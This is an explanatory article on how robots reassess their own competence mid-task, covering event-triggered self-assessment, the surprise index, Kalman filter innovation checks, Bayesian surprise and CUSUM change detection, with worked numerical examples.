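# How robots reassess their own competence during a task

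## Why a robot's confidence needs revising during a task

In robot self-assessment, a robot computes how well it can carry out an assigned task. The simplest kind runs once, before the robot starts. A harder kind runs during the task, because by then the ground, the assignment or the robot itself may differ from what its software assumed.

A search-and-rescue team looking for survivors after a disaster might send a self-driving ground robot into a site too dangerous for people to enter, while a supervisor follows its video and position data from a safe distance. Before departure, the robot simulates the drive on its map and reports high confidence that it will reach its goal in time. Halfway there, debris falls across the route, but the map still shows the route as clear. The robot stops, and the supervisor's screen still shows the original confidence estimate.

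*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a 2024 paper by the roboticists Nicholas Conlon, Nisar Ahmed and Daniel Szafir, outlines the case for revising a robot's confidence during a task. A supervisor who relies on an outdated confidence estimate may push the robot past what it can do. If the robot then fails without warning, the supervisor may use it less from then on, even for tasks it does well. A supervisor who distrusts a capable robot also ends up driving it unnecessarily.

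### Competence and the robot's estimate of it

Competence, also called competency or proficiency, is a robot's actual ability to meet a stated standard on a given task in given conditions. Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, treat it as depending on the probability and extent of success, the time allowed, the range of environments the robot may meet, and the standard that applies. For example, a robot can be competent to complete a route within five minutes but not within two.

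In this field, self-confidence means a robot's computed estimate of its own competence, given as a number or a label, and it can be wrong. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between self-confidence and competence with a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. One way to check the truck's estimates is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. If the truck predicts a zero chance of success before every run and the gang catches it every time, it gets a perfect score of 0 for its estimates, even though it never completes a delivery.

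To compute such an estimate before a task, a robot needs a world model, which represents the robot and its surroundings and lets the software sample possible future trajectories. This may be a detailed physics simulation or a learned model such as a neural network. The robot runs the task in the world model several times and looks at how the runs turn out.

The supervisor uses the result to set the level of autonomy, which is the robot's share of control at a given moment. The level ranges from a person driving by remote control to the robot making all the decisions. Either the supervisor or the robot can initiate a change in level during a task.

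Norton and colleagues sort assessments by when they happen. An a priori assessment predicts performance before the task. An in situ assessment, made during the task, lets the robot or the team adapt. A post hoc assessment, made afterwards, informs later behaviour and learning. For the doughnut truck, a dispatcher would use an a priori assessment to decide whether to send it, an in situ one when news of a closed road arrives, and a post hoc one to decide whether the truck needs better software. Before the task, the robot has its simulations and perhaps a record of earlier jobs. During the task, it can also use what has happened so far.

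### How a good estimate goes out of date

Self-assessments reported before a task help people. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022) describes an online study in which participants could steer a robot through a grid world or let it drive itself. A report before the task aligned their trust with the robot's proficiency and improved performance. In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) summarise a larger study in which 255 paid participants each decided 40 times whether to dispatch a doughnut truck. Self-confidence reports had a strong positive effect on their scores, a weaker one on their stated trust, and almost none on how long they took to decide. But the participants' role ended when they made the dispatch decision, so they could not reconsider it in response to anything that happened on the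 road.

During a longer task, something can usually change after a robot first estimates its competence. Israelsen and colleagues point out that every decision-making program rests on assumptions its designers made to keep the problem manageable, such as that a truck fits on every road or that roadside sensors work in any weather. While these assumptions hold, the robot is likely to be about as competent as its designers intended. When one fails, that likelihood drops, often sharply, but the estimate made before the task doesn't reflect the failure.

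Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, tested how this staleness affects performance. A simulated robot had to deliver cargo to one of three goals on a 50-by-50 grid, past craters that damaged it and dust zones that disturbed its movement. The first version of the robot picked a goal at random. The second computed its confidence for each goal at the start and drove to the one with the highest confidence. The third did the same, but recomputed whenever the obstacles in view differed from its predictions, and could then switch goals. Each version attempted 100 deliveries in each setting. With fixed obstacles, the second and third versions performed equally well, and both beat random choice. When the experimenters moved the obstacles at time step 10 without notifying the robot, the third version made significantly more deliveries than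 either of the others.

That is fairly clean evidence that revision helps, though the set-up favoured it. The world model used the same rules of movement as the test environment, so only its obstacle map could be wrong, and the robot could see errors there from ten squares away. A real robot's simulator has other faults, including some that the robot's sensors can't detect.

### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

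Much of this work belongs to a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, or FaMSeC, which splits self-confidence into five factors. They cover how well the robot has interpreted the user's intent, how well its world model matches reality, how good its solver is (the algorithm that turns the model into a plan), how likely the plan is to produce acceptable outcomes, and how the robot has done on similar tasks before. Two of these factors matter for revising an estimate mid-task. Model Quality Assessment, or MQA, scores from 0 to 1 how well current observations match the world model's predictions. Generalized Outcome Assessment, or GOA, uses simulated runs of the task to score the robot's confidence that it will reach a target outcome, such as arriving within 60 seconds. Because GOA depends on the world model being right, Israelsen and colleagues treat low confidence in the model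 as a reason to question even a high outcome estimate.

### Three ways to keep the estimate current

The obvious remedy is to repeat the a priori assessment on a fixed schedule, but its main drawback is computing time. In the simulation experiments of *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, one outcome assessment required ten drives in a detailed simulator and took 46 seconds on average, against a standard of 60 seconds for the whole drive. A robot that repeated this once a minute on a ten-minute mission would spend nearly eight of those minutes computing, mostly to confirm that nothing had changed. A longer interval reduces computing but delays the response when something goes wrong. On a five-minute schedule, if debris falls at a random moment, the new assessment starts two and a half minutes later on average. One advantage of a fixed schedule is that it doesn't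 need a detector to identify the change first.

Continuous updating removes the wait for a reassessment. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of large pretrained models for controlling factory robots, lists a continuously generated confidence score for the rest of the operation among its criteria for reliable systems. But anything a robot computes at every moment must require little computation, and a full set of simulated runs requires too much. Many continuous methods therefore measure something narrower than the outcome of the task. Some track signs of the robot's health, and others track whether the designers' assumptions still hold. Such readings can show immediately that the robot is degraded, but not whether the degradation will affect the result, since a slow wheel, for example, does no harm if the deadline is generous.

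Israelsen and colleagues also note that a sophisticated system may rest on a very large number of assumptions, and that checking them all could take more computation than the decision-making itself. A broken assumption also doesn't mean the robot will fail, since the truck may still get through if the gang's motorcycles break down. Another family of continuous methods classifies the robot's behaviour as good or poor, which requires recorded examples of both. Examples of poor behaviour can be hard or impossible to collect when they involve wrecking the robot.

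Event-triggered updating runs a quick check continuously and a slower assessment only when the check indicates a need for it. ET-GOA, the algorithm in the experiments with the 46-second assessment, works this way. Each check took 0.003 seconds, so checking once a second for ten minutes would take under two seconds of computing. The updating version of the delivery robot used the same approach.

Several kinds of events can prompt a robot to reassess its competence. Norton and colleagues list occasions on which robots make new plans, including changes in the environment, lack of progress and drift from what the user intended, and each could also prompt a reassessment. In *Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020), the robot first checks whether its current environment is familiar. If it is, the robot generalises from earlier experience, and if not, it asks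 a person about its competence. In *iAm.md* (2026), failures during execution lead a code-writing agent to revise the checks it uses to assess the robot's skills, and the revised checks stay in use when the request changes.

The weakness of the event-triggered approach is that it depends entirely on the check. If a change doesn't affect the variables that the robot compares, the robot keeps its old estimate indefinitely, whereas a schedule would eventually make it reassess. If the check is too sensitive, it produces false triggers, and the robot stops to reassess when nothing relevant to its competence has changed. Each false trigger would have taken about 46 seconds in the experiments above. A designer can still add an occasional scheduled assessment as a backstop, but the time savings come from the check.

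### From prediction to report

The blocked search robot shows how the parts of an event-triggered method fit together. Before leaving, the robot runs its world model several times and stores, for each second of the drive, the spread of positions it could plausibly have reached. During the drive, it compares its measured position with the stored spread for that second. Position is the indicator here, a state variable the designer has chosen for this comparison. One way to score the match is the surprise index, the probability under the model of outcomes less likely than the one observed. The score stays high while the robot keeps to its predicted pace. Once the debris stops the robot, the predicted positions continue towards the goal while its real position stays the same, so the match gets worse every second.

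The robot starts a new assessment when the score falls below a threshold set by the designer. This trigger shows only that the predictions no longer fit. The cause could be debris or a failing motor, and the task may or may not be in danger.

The robot next needs to correct its model, so it adds an obstacle to its simulator with roughly the size and position that its camera measured. Without this correction, the simulated robots would drive straight through the place where the debris lies, and the supervisor would receive a new estimate that repeats the old mistake. Repeating the assessment on a schedule would not help, because the uncorrected model would produce the same answer.

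With the obstacle in place, the simulated robots also stop, and the new estimate falls. The last step is the report, a message about competence sent to the supervisor. It might be a number, a label such as "very bad confidence", or a sentence. Norton and colleagues imagine a workshop robot announcing, "I am unlikely to pick up the bin without dropping it." A trigger need not produce a report. If the new estimate equals the old one, the supervisor may have no use for a message, and a robot that announced every trigger could overwhelm its supervisor with alarms.

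### Competence can rise as well as fall

Debris can block a robot's path, but crews also clear it, and a path that the map shows as blocked may turn out to be open. If a system reported only drops in the robot's confidence, the supervisor would know when to take over but not when to hand control back, and would keep driving a robot that could manage alone.

Conlon and colleagues used a second simulation, with a single goal, to test how a robot's confidence responds when a task becomes harder or easier partway through. In one condition the route began clear, obstacles appeared at time step 10, and they vanished at step 30. The other condition went from hard to easy and back to hard. Over 100 runs of each, the robot's confidence followed the difficulty of the task in both directions, and it differed significantly between the two conditions at the start and after each change. The choice of indicators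 probably helped, because the robot compared the number of craters and dust zones it could see with the number it expected, so a missing crater could be as unexpected as a new one. A robot that compared only its position would not have detected that the route had cleared further ahead.

The 2024 paper also demonstrates the system on a physical robot, using a cardboard box as debris. The robot stopped at the box, reassessed and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it around the box and handed control back. The robot then reassessed, reported "very good confidence" and drove to the goal by itself. The team ran this ten times with the paper's first author as the supervisor. The runs show that the loop works on real hardware, but they don't reliably show how other people would respond to the robot's reports, because the supervisor had helped design the system.

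## Measuring how far an observation departs from a prediction

The distance between a robot's measured and predicted positions is hard to interpret without knowing how much the simulated runs varied. A robot 1.2 m from its predicted position has probably met something its world model lacks if the runs all agreed to within half a metre, but 1.2 m is ordinary if they differed by several metres. The surprise index accounts for this spread by adding up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the observed one. It is close to 0 for a very surprising outcome and close to 1 for an unsurprising one.

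### From medical diagnosis to robots

J. D. F. Habbema proposed the index in 1976, in a chapter on diagnosing combinations of diseases. In *Conflict and Surprise*, Laskey (2013, first published 1991) explains that a low probability isn't enough to identify an odd case, because when a case has many uncertain findings, every combination of them is improbable, including the typical ones. Habbema therefore compared each combination with the others that might have occurred. He defined a set of surprising combinations, each less probable than any outside the set, and kept the set's total probability below a chosen limit. Cases that fell in the set received extra diagnostic attention.

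*Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict* (Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues, 1990) reports that Habbema thought a limit between 1% and 10% was realistic for the surprise index. In the paper's example, Mr Holmes learns that his burglar alarm has gone off, but the seismometer in his house, which a burglar's footsteps should disturb, shows no vibration. The surprise index for this pair of findings is 3%, so a 10% limit would flag it but a 1% limit would not.

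Jensen and colleagues count every outcome no more probable than the observed one, which includes the observed outcome itself. Zagorecki, Kozniewski and Druzdzel (2015), in *An Approximation of Surprise Index as a Measure of Confidence*, count only outcomes that are strictly less probable. For a continuous quantity such as position, the two versions agree. For discrete outcomes they can differ completely. All sequences of fair coin tosses are equally likely, so the strict version gives every sequence a score of 0, and the other version gives every sequence a 1. A robot that monitors a count could run into the same problem. If its world model predicts exactly three craters in view and it sees three, the strict index is 0, and the robot would reassess for no reason. (An older "surprise index" by Warren Weaver, which Cook (2024) describes in *A surprising result about surprise index*, is a different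 quantity: the average probability of an outcome divided by the probability of the observed one.)

The index is also hard to compute exactly, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of findings. Twenty yes-or-no findings have about a million combinations, and forty have about a trillion. Zagorecki and colleagues avoid listing them all by drawing sample cases from the model, taking the logarithm of each case's probability and fitting a normal curve to the results. The share of the area under the curve that lies below the observed case's log probability approximates the index. They presented the method at a symposium on self-confidence in autonomous systems and suggested using it with separate diagnostic models for an aircraft's avionics, propulsion and sensors. Their three-page paper reports no measurements of the approximation's error.

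In the delivery-robot experiments, Conlon and colleagues used the index to trigger reassessment. They limited computation by scoring a few state variables one at a time.

### The formula for a Gaussian prediction

There is a case in which the exact index requires no list of outcomes. Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, derive a formula for predictions that follow a Gaussian, or normal, distribution. The probability density of an observation y then depends only on its squared Mahalanobis distance from the predicted mean μ:

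ε = (y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ)

Here C is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each measured value and how the values vary together. With a single value, ε is the number of standard deviations between observation and prediction, squared. (The paper uses the name "Mahalanobis distance" for half of ε, but the next step needs the whole.)

The density falls steadily as ε grows, so the outcomes less likely than the observed one are exactly those with a larger ε. If the prediction is correct, ε follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, where d is the number of measured values. This is the distribution of the sum of d squared, independent standard normal variables. The surprise index is therefore the probability of a larger value:

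SI = 1 − F_d(ε)

F_d is the chi-square distribution function, which gives the probability of a value no greater than ε. Ratheesh and colleagues found that the formula agreed well with a brute-force calculation on a grid for a simulated two-dimensional position sensor.

Suppose the world model predicts that the robot will be 10 m along its route, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, but the robot is at 11.2 m. That position is 2.4 standard deviations from the prediction, so ε is 5.76 and the index is about 0.016. With a standard deviation of 1 m, the same position is 1.2 standard deviations away, and the index is about 0.23. With a trigger threshold of 0.05, only the first case would start a reassessment.

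The predicted spread therefore matters as much as the error, and a robot's estimate of it may be rough. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, the software modelled the ten simulated positions for each second as a normal distribution. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter. A true value of 0.5 m could easily be estimated as 0.38 m or 0.62 m, which would move the index for the robot at 11.2 m from 0.002 to 0.05.

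Ten runs may also happen to give nearly identical results, which makes even the smallest error look extreme. To prevent this, the experimenters set a minimum variance equivalent to a standard deviation of 1 m. But at that minimum, the robot must be almost 2 m from its predicted position before the index drops below 0.05, and the whole test area measured only 4 by 10 m.

A normal distribution can also be the wrong shape. If half the simulated runs pass 2 m to the left of an obstacle and half pass 2 m to the right, the fitted normal distribution is centred on the obstacle. A robot that ends up there gets the highest score, 1, although none of the simulated runs went there.

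### Combining several indicators

ET-GOA, the event-triggered algorithm from these experiments, scores each indicator separately and uses the lowest score as its MQA. The delivery robot reassessed its competence if its score for either craters or dust zones fell below 0.05, which could happen before the robot reached a new obstacle. The later ground robot used its x, y and z coordinates, which depart from their predictions only after something has disturbed the robot's movement.

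Taking the minimum is quick and identifies the indicator that is furthest off, but it can miss a deviation spread over several indicators. If two independent indicators are each 1.8 standard deviations off, each scores 0.072, and neither falls below a threshold of 0.05. Scored jointly, they have an ε of 6.48 with two degrees of freedom and an index of 0.039, which is below the threshold.

The gap between the individual scores and the joint index can be much larger for indicators that normally move together. On a straight drive, the left and right wheel speeds might have a correlation of 0.9. If the left wheel runs one standard deviation fast and the right wheel one standard deviation slow, each scores an unremarkable 0.32, but their joint index is below 0.0001 because their speeds almost never differ this way.

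Joint scoring can be less sensitive than taking the minimum. If one of three independent indicators is 2.1 standard deviations off and the other two match perfectly, the minimum is 0.036 but the joint index is 0.22, because the two good matches dilute the bad one. A joint score also requires an estimate of how the indicators vary together, and ten simulated runs give a poor one. But each added indicator gives the minimum another chance to be low by luck. With three independent indicators and a threshold of 0.05, a single check has about a 14% chance of a false alarm.

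### The Kalman filter's version of the test

Engineers use nearly the same calculation to check Kalman filters, algorithms that track a moving object from noisy measurements. At each step the filter predicts the next measurement, then corrects its estimate when the measurement arrives. The difference between the predicted and actual measurements is called the innovation. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (Griebel, Müller and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard check, called the normalized innovation squared, or NIS. It is the innovation's squared Mahalanobis distance, so it follows a chi-square distribution when the filter's assumptions hold. For a single measurement, the surprise index is the probability of a larger NIS.

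A related score, the normalized estimation error squared, compares the filter's estimate with the object's true state. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) reports that this score can therefore be used only in simulations and in tests with an external reference system. NIS requires only the measurements, so a robot can compute it while working.

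In practice, a Kalman filter differs from ET-GOA mainly in the age of its predictions. The filter makes a new prediction after every measurement, whereas ET-GOA keeps its stored predictions until the next reassessment. Suppose a robot should drive at 0.5 m per second but drives at only half that speed. After eight seconds, it is 2 m behind its stored prediction and falling further back. A filter that relies heavily on its position sensor corrects its estimate every second, so each innovation stays around 0.25 m. Comparison with the older prediction shows the total delay, which is what matters for a deadline.

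Griebel and colleagues give a version of the filter check that averages the NIS over a window of recent measurements. If the average is well above the number of measured values, the filter underestimates its uncertainty, and if it is well below, the filter overestimates it. A trigger that responds only to a low surprise index can't detect overestimated uncertainty, though a designer could look for an index that stays near 1 for too long. A short window gives only weak evidence of either fault, so Griebel and colleagues propose an alternative score that comes with a measure of its own uncertainty.

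Software that discards outliers can make the test useless. Many tracking systems use a gate, which rejects measurements too far from the prediction. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) reports that NIS values from the accepted measurements no longer follow the usual distribution. With one measured value and a gate that rejects the most extreme 5%, the average NIS of a correct filter drops from 1 to about 0.76. The effect is worse for a surprise trigger, because every measurement that passes such a gate has an index of at least 0.05, so a trigger set below 0.05 could never fire. The robot therefore has to score its measurements before it removes the outliers.

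### Log-likelihood and Bayesian surprise

A more familiar measure is Shannon surprise, the negative logarithm of an observation's probability. In *Mutual Information Surprise*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) illustrate its weakness with a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. Each exact landing point has a low probability and so a high score, although none would surprise someone who knew that every point was equally likely.

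The same problem arises with robot positions. With natural logarithms and distances in metres, the robot that was 2.4 standard deviations from its prediction scores about 3.1. A robot exactly at its predicted position, but with a predicted standard deviation of 20 m, scores 3.9, so the perfect match counts as more surprising than the miss. Changing the units from metres to centimetres adds another 4.6 to both scores. The surprise index is 1 for the perfect match in any units, which makes it much easier to choose a threshold.

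Wang and colleagues discuss subtracting the score of the most probable outcome as one remedy, but object that this outcome is usually impossible to identify in practice. With a Gaussian prediction, however, the most probable outcome is the mean, and subtracting its score leaves half of ε, which ranks observations in the same order as the surprise index.

Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the beliefs after the observation from those before it, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* illustrates this with a television screen full of static. Each new pattern of dots is extremely improbable, so its Shannon surprise stays high. But once the viewer knows that the screen shows static, further patterns don't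 change the viewer's beliefs, so Bayesian surprise falls.

The drawback of Bayesian surprise for a robot is that new observations hardly change beliefs based on a lot of data. Suppose a robot estimates a fixed quantity from repeated readings, and a new reading lies 2.4 standard deviations of the sensor noise from its current estimate. The Bayesian surprise is about 0.24 after ten earlier readings but only 0.03 after a hundred. A robot with long experience of its motors might therefore barely respond to the first sign of a fault.

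This fading affects beliefs about fixed quantities. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) instead uses Bayesian surprise to compare a learned world model's belief about the next state before and after the sensor data arrive. Because the model makes a new prediction at every step, past data don't build up in the same way. In two test domains, surprise rose in proportion to the added noise. The system also scores groups of sensors separately, and it stops relying on the full combined observation if one group is abnormally surprising. Bayesian surprise may be easier to use than a surprise index when a learned model already computes both beliefs, but it has no fixed upper limit.

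### One moment or the whole trajectory

Wang and colleagues also criticise both kinds of surprise for scoring observations one at a time. ET-GOA's MQA has the same limitation because each check assesses only the latest state. Ratheesh and colleagues instead treat all the measurements so far as one long observation and compute a single index for the sequence.

Scoring each reading separately and scoring the whole sequence detect different problems. Suppose that a robot's readings have independent errors and that twenty in a row are 1.5 standard deviations off. Each reading scores 0.13, so a trigger at 0.05 never fires, but the sequence as a whole scores about 0.001. If a hundred normal readings come before a sudden error of four standard deviations, the last reading scores 0.00006 but the whole sequence scores about 0.15, so a long run of normal readings can hide an abrupt failure. Scoring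 a window of recent readings, as with the averaged NIS, is a compromise between the two approaches.

Real errors are seldom independent over time. A robot that starts slightly ahead of its assumed position will probably still be ahead a minute later, and a sequence score that ignored this would count the same error repeatedly. Ratheesh and colleagues' formula therefore includes the covariance between measurements at different times.

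### The spacecraft simulations

Ratheesh and colleagues tested the sequence score on a simulated spacecraft that had to stay near a halo orbit, a looping path in the Sun–Earth system. Small errors grow quickly on such orbits. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) chose the corrections. The surprise index was calculated only by comparing the measured trajectory with the expected one, without using the policy's internal workings.

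In the first test, the spacecraft followed the reference orbit exactly, and the researchers varied its sensor noise. They ran 100 simulations at each of five variances: 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the value in the model. The index quickly approached 1 when the sensor was less noisy than the model assumed, approached 0 when it was noisier, and averaged 0.5 when the noise matched the model.

That average is what the theory predicts, because the index of a correct model is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. At any given moment, 5% of healthy runs will therefore score below 0.05. For the same reason, a value of 0.9 is no better a sign than 0.4. An index that stays close to 1 shows that the model's predictions are too wide.

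The clear separation came from summing ε over many measurements. The sensor measured six values at a time, so a correct model gives an average ε of 6 per measurement. If the actual variance is 1.5 times the modelled variance, the average is 9, and a single measurement with that score has an index of 0.17. After a hundred such measurements, the total would be around 900 against an expected 600, roughly nine standard deviations too high.

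In the second test, the policy controlled the spacecraft and made 15 corrections during one orbit. The researchers drew the starting state from a distribution with 1, 3 or 5 times the covariance used in training, again with 100 runs each. In all three cases, the spacecraft followed the reference for more than two-thirds of the orbit, and the average index stayed near 0.5. The index fell as the trajectories began to diverge, which happened earlier when the initial uncertainty was larger. In one run, the index stayed above 0.8 for most of the orbit and fell sharply at the end, when the spacecraft drifted away.

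The index clearly followed the divergence in these simulations. It is harder to tell whether the index gave a useful warning, because the paper sets no trigger threshold and so reports neither detection delays nor false triggers. The paper also doesn't compare the index with a simpler signal, such as the distance from the reference orbit.

The index took a lot of computation because its formula requires inverting a covariance matrix that covers all the measurements together. For 100 measurements of six values each, the matrix is 600 by 600. With standard methods, doubling the number of measurements makes the inversion take about eight times as long. Ratheesh and colleagues therefore used only 100 evenly spaced measurements per orbit, and caution that large systems or long missions could make the calculation intractable.

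For linear systems with Gaussian noise, a Kalman filter avoids the large matrix. Its innovations at different times are uncorrelated, and their NIS values add up to the ε of the whole sequence, so the robot can update the score with one small matrix at a time. The spacecraft's motion is highly nonlinear, so the sum would only approximate ε.

### What surprise cannot show

If a robot monitors only its position and its gripper motor fails, its MQA stays high as it moves toward an object it can no longer pick up. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* advises designers to include the state variables they expect a change in competence to affect. This works for the failures designers foresee. Monitoring all the other variables as well would produce more triggers by chance.

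Very wide predictions have a similar effect. If the standard deviation of the predicted position is 5 m, a robot stuck 3 m behind schedule has an index of 0.55. This is more likely late in a task, because simulated runs usually spread out as they go further ahead. The robot can narrow its predictions by simulating again from its current position, but in ET-GOA it does so only after a trigger.

The formula also squares the error, so a robot that is harmlessly 1.2 m ahead of schedule gets the same score as one 1.2 m behind, and may start a reassessment that changes nothing. If the world model predicts that the robot will probably get stuck, getting stuck is unsurprising.

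An unlikely observation counts against a model only if some alternative makes it more likely, as Laskey's analysis shows, so an index of 0.016 does not mean there is a 98.4% chance that the model is wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance beforehand that something has gone wrong, in which case the robot could be anywhere along a 20 m route with equal probability. Under the original model, it should be at 10 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the robot is found at 11.2 m, the chance that something is wrong is still about 1.1%, because that position is almost as likely under the original model as under the alternative. If it is found at 8 m, four standard deviations off, the chance rises to about 65%.

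To do this calculation, a robot needs a model of what happens when its main model fails. Laskey notes that the reason for using a simplified model in the first place is to avoid the effort such a model requires, and suggests crude "straw models" that capture a few ways things could go wrong. A robot can also look for an explanation after the surprise. In the example by Jensen and colleagues, Holmes considers whether a flood could have set off his alarm. The alarm and the still seismometer raise the probability of a flood from 0.1% to only about 5%. When he sees heavy rain through the window, the probability rises to 84%.

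## Deciding when to trigger: detection delay against false triggers

A robot that reassesses whenever its surprise index drops below 0.05 will often do so even when its world model is correct, because 5% of checks on a continuous indicator fall below that threshold by chance. At one check a second, a single indicator produces an average of three false triggers a minute. With three independent indicators, the chance that at least one falls below the threshold is 14% per check, which produces an average of between eight and nine false triggers a minute.

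That leaves an average of seven seconds between false triggers, while one reassessment in the ET-GOA experiments took 46 seconds. A robot with those figures would spend about 87% of its time reassessing. Designers can make false triggers much rarer, but doing so usually lengthens the detection delay, the time from a real change to the trigger it causes.

### What moves the false-trigger rate

Indicators that move together produce fewer false triggers than independent ones. At a threshold of 0.05, two independent indicators give a false-trigger rate of almost 10% per check. Two with a correlation of 0.9 give about 7%, because they tend to cross the threshold at the same time. For three indicators with Gaussian errors, the rate is between 5% and 14% whatever their correlations.

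The predicted spread matters far more. If the true standard deviation of the robot's position is 0.5 m, ET-GOA's minimum spread of 1 m allows a trigger only when the error is at least 3.9 true standard deviations. One indicator reaches that threshold by chance about once every three hours, and three indicators about once an hour. But the inflated spread also delays detection of real faults. If a fault puts the robot 1.2 m off, the trigger comes after about 16 seconds on average, compared with 1.5 seconds for the correct spread.

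Underestimating the spread causes more false triggers. Even with a perfect simulator, a mean and standard deviation estimated from ten simulated runs are imprecise enough to raise the false-trigger rate for one indicator from 5% to about 9%.

Errors also persist from one check to the next. If consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.9, a surprising check is followed by another 59% of the time, instead of 5%. The robot still gets about 180 surprising checks an hour, but they arrive in about 70 clusters instead of 170. This helps a robot that reassesses once per cluster, but it makes any method that treats repeated surprises as strong evidence less reliable, including most of the remedies below. The delays given for those remedies assume independent errors unless stated otherwise.

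### Lower thresholds and persistence rules

The average run length is the mean time between false triggers while nothing has changed. A designer might want an average run length of one hour, or 3,600 checks at one check per second.

The simplest way to average one false trigger an hour is to lower the threshold to 1/3,600 (about 0.00028), so that the robot triggers only when its indicator is at least 3.6 standard deviations from its expected value. This works well for gross failures but is slow to detect mild ones. If a fault shifts the indicator by one standard deviation and the shift lasts, the robot detects it in six seconds on average with the old threshold of 0.05, and in almost four minutes with the new one.

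With several indicators, the designer can divide the threshold by the number of indicators (a Bonferroni correction). This keeps the combined false-trigger rate within the target however the indicators are correlated. With three indicators, each gets a threshold of about 0.00009, and a one-standard-deviation shift in one of them takes about nine minutes to detect.

A persistence rule triggers only after several surprising checks in a row. At a threshold of 0.05, requiring two in a row raises the average run length of a single indicator from 20 seconds to seven minutes, and requiring three raises it to more than two hours. With three in a row, the designer can loosen the threshold to 0.067 and return to one false trigger an hour. A shift of one standard deviation then takes about 145 seconds to detect, which is an improvement on four minutes but still slow.

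Part of the remaining delay arises because the surprise index ignores the direction of an error. A robot stuck behind debris always misses its prediction in the same direction. If the rule also requires the three errors to point the same way, the delay drops to about 70 seconds at the same false-trigger rate.

A persistence rule can't trigger before its last required reading, however extreme the first one is. Its low false-trigger rate also depends heavily on errors being independent. If consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.9, two surprising checks in a row occur on 3% of checks, compared with 0.25% if errors are independent.

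### The cumulative sum test

A persistence rule resets after one normal reading and treats an error just past the threshold the same as an enormous one. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps a running total of the evidence instead. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) traces the theory that followed.

The designer first specifies two distributions for a reading x: f₀ while nothing has changed, and f₁ after the change. Each new reading gets a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive when f₁ explains the reading better:

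Zₙ = log [f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ)]

The test adds this to the total and replaces any negative total with zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ), starting from W₀ = 0

The robot triggers when Wₙ reaches a threshold h.

For the search robot, x could be its distance behind schedule in standard deviations. Normally x averages 0, and the designer wants to detect a rise to an average of 1. With Gaussian errors, Z is x − 0.5. Readings of 0.3, 1.4, −0.2, 2.1 and 0.9 give totals of 0, 0.9, 0.2, 1.8 and 2.2. The third reading lowers the total, which stays above 0.

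Before a change, Z averages −0.5, so the total keeps returning to zero. Without the floor at zero, an hour of normal driving would leave the total at about −1,800, and after a fault it would take another hour to climb back to zero. After the change, Z averages +0.5 and the total climbs. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀, written D, which equals δ²/2 for a Gaussian shift of δ standard deviations.

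If h equals the natural logarithm of the desired average run length, the actual average run length is at least that long. The total climbs by D per reading, so

detection delay ≈ log(average run length) / D

If the robot checks once a second and averages one false trigger an hour, log 3,600 is 8.2, and dividing by a D of 0.5 gives a delay of about 16 seconds. A one-sided threshold on single readings, in the same direction and with the same average run length, takes about 140 seconds.

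The CUSUM delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false triggers, so making false triggers rarer adds little delay. Reducing them from one an hour to one every ten hours adds less than five seconds to the CUSUM delay, but raises the delay of the single-reading threshold from 140 seconds to nearly 14 minutes.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

No method has the shortest expected delay for every possible time of change at a given average run length. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, therefore compared methods by their expected delay under the least favourable time of change and the least favourable readings before it. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain, Lorden showed that as the average run length grows, no method can make this worst-case delay shorter than log(average run length)/D, and that CUSUM achieves this bound. Moustakides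 (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, strengthened the result by proving that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every average run length, not just very long ones.

These results hold only when the readings are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known. The Shiryaev–Roberts test adds up the evidence for every possible starting time of the change, while CUSUM uses only the starting time with the most evidence. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that expected delays are shorter with Shiryaev–Roberts when the change comes late and with CUSUM when it comes early.

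### How the gap narrows for large shifts

The threshold of 8.2 is higher than it needs to be. A closer approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives an average run length of more than six hours. Lowering the threshold to about 6.3 reduces the average run length to one hour and the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation to 13 seconds.

The table uses that threshold. All three rules detect errors in one direction only and produce one false trigger an hour. The delays are averages in seconds.

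| Lasting shift (standard deviations) | Single reading | Three in a row | CUSUM tuned to a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 634 | 296 | 56 |
| 1 | 141 | 48 | 13 |
| 2 | 14 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

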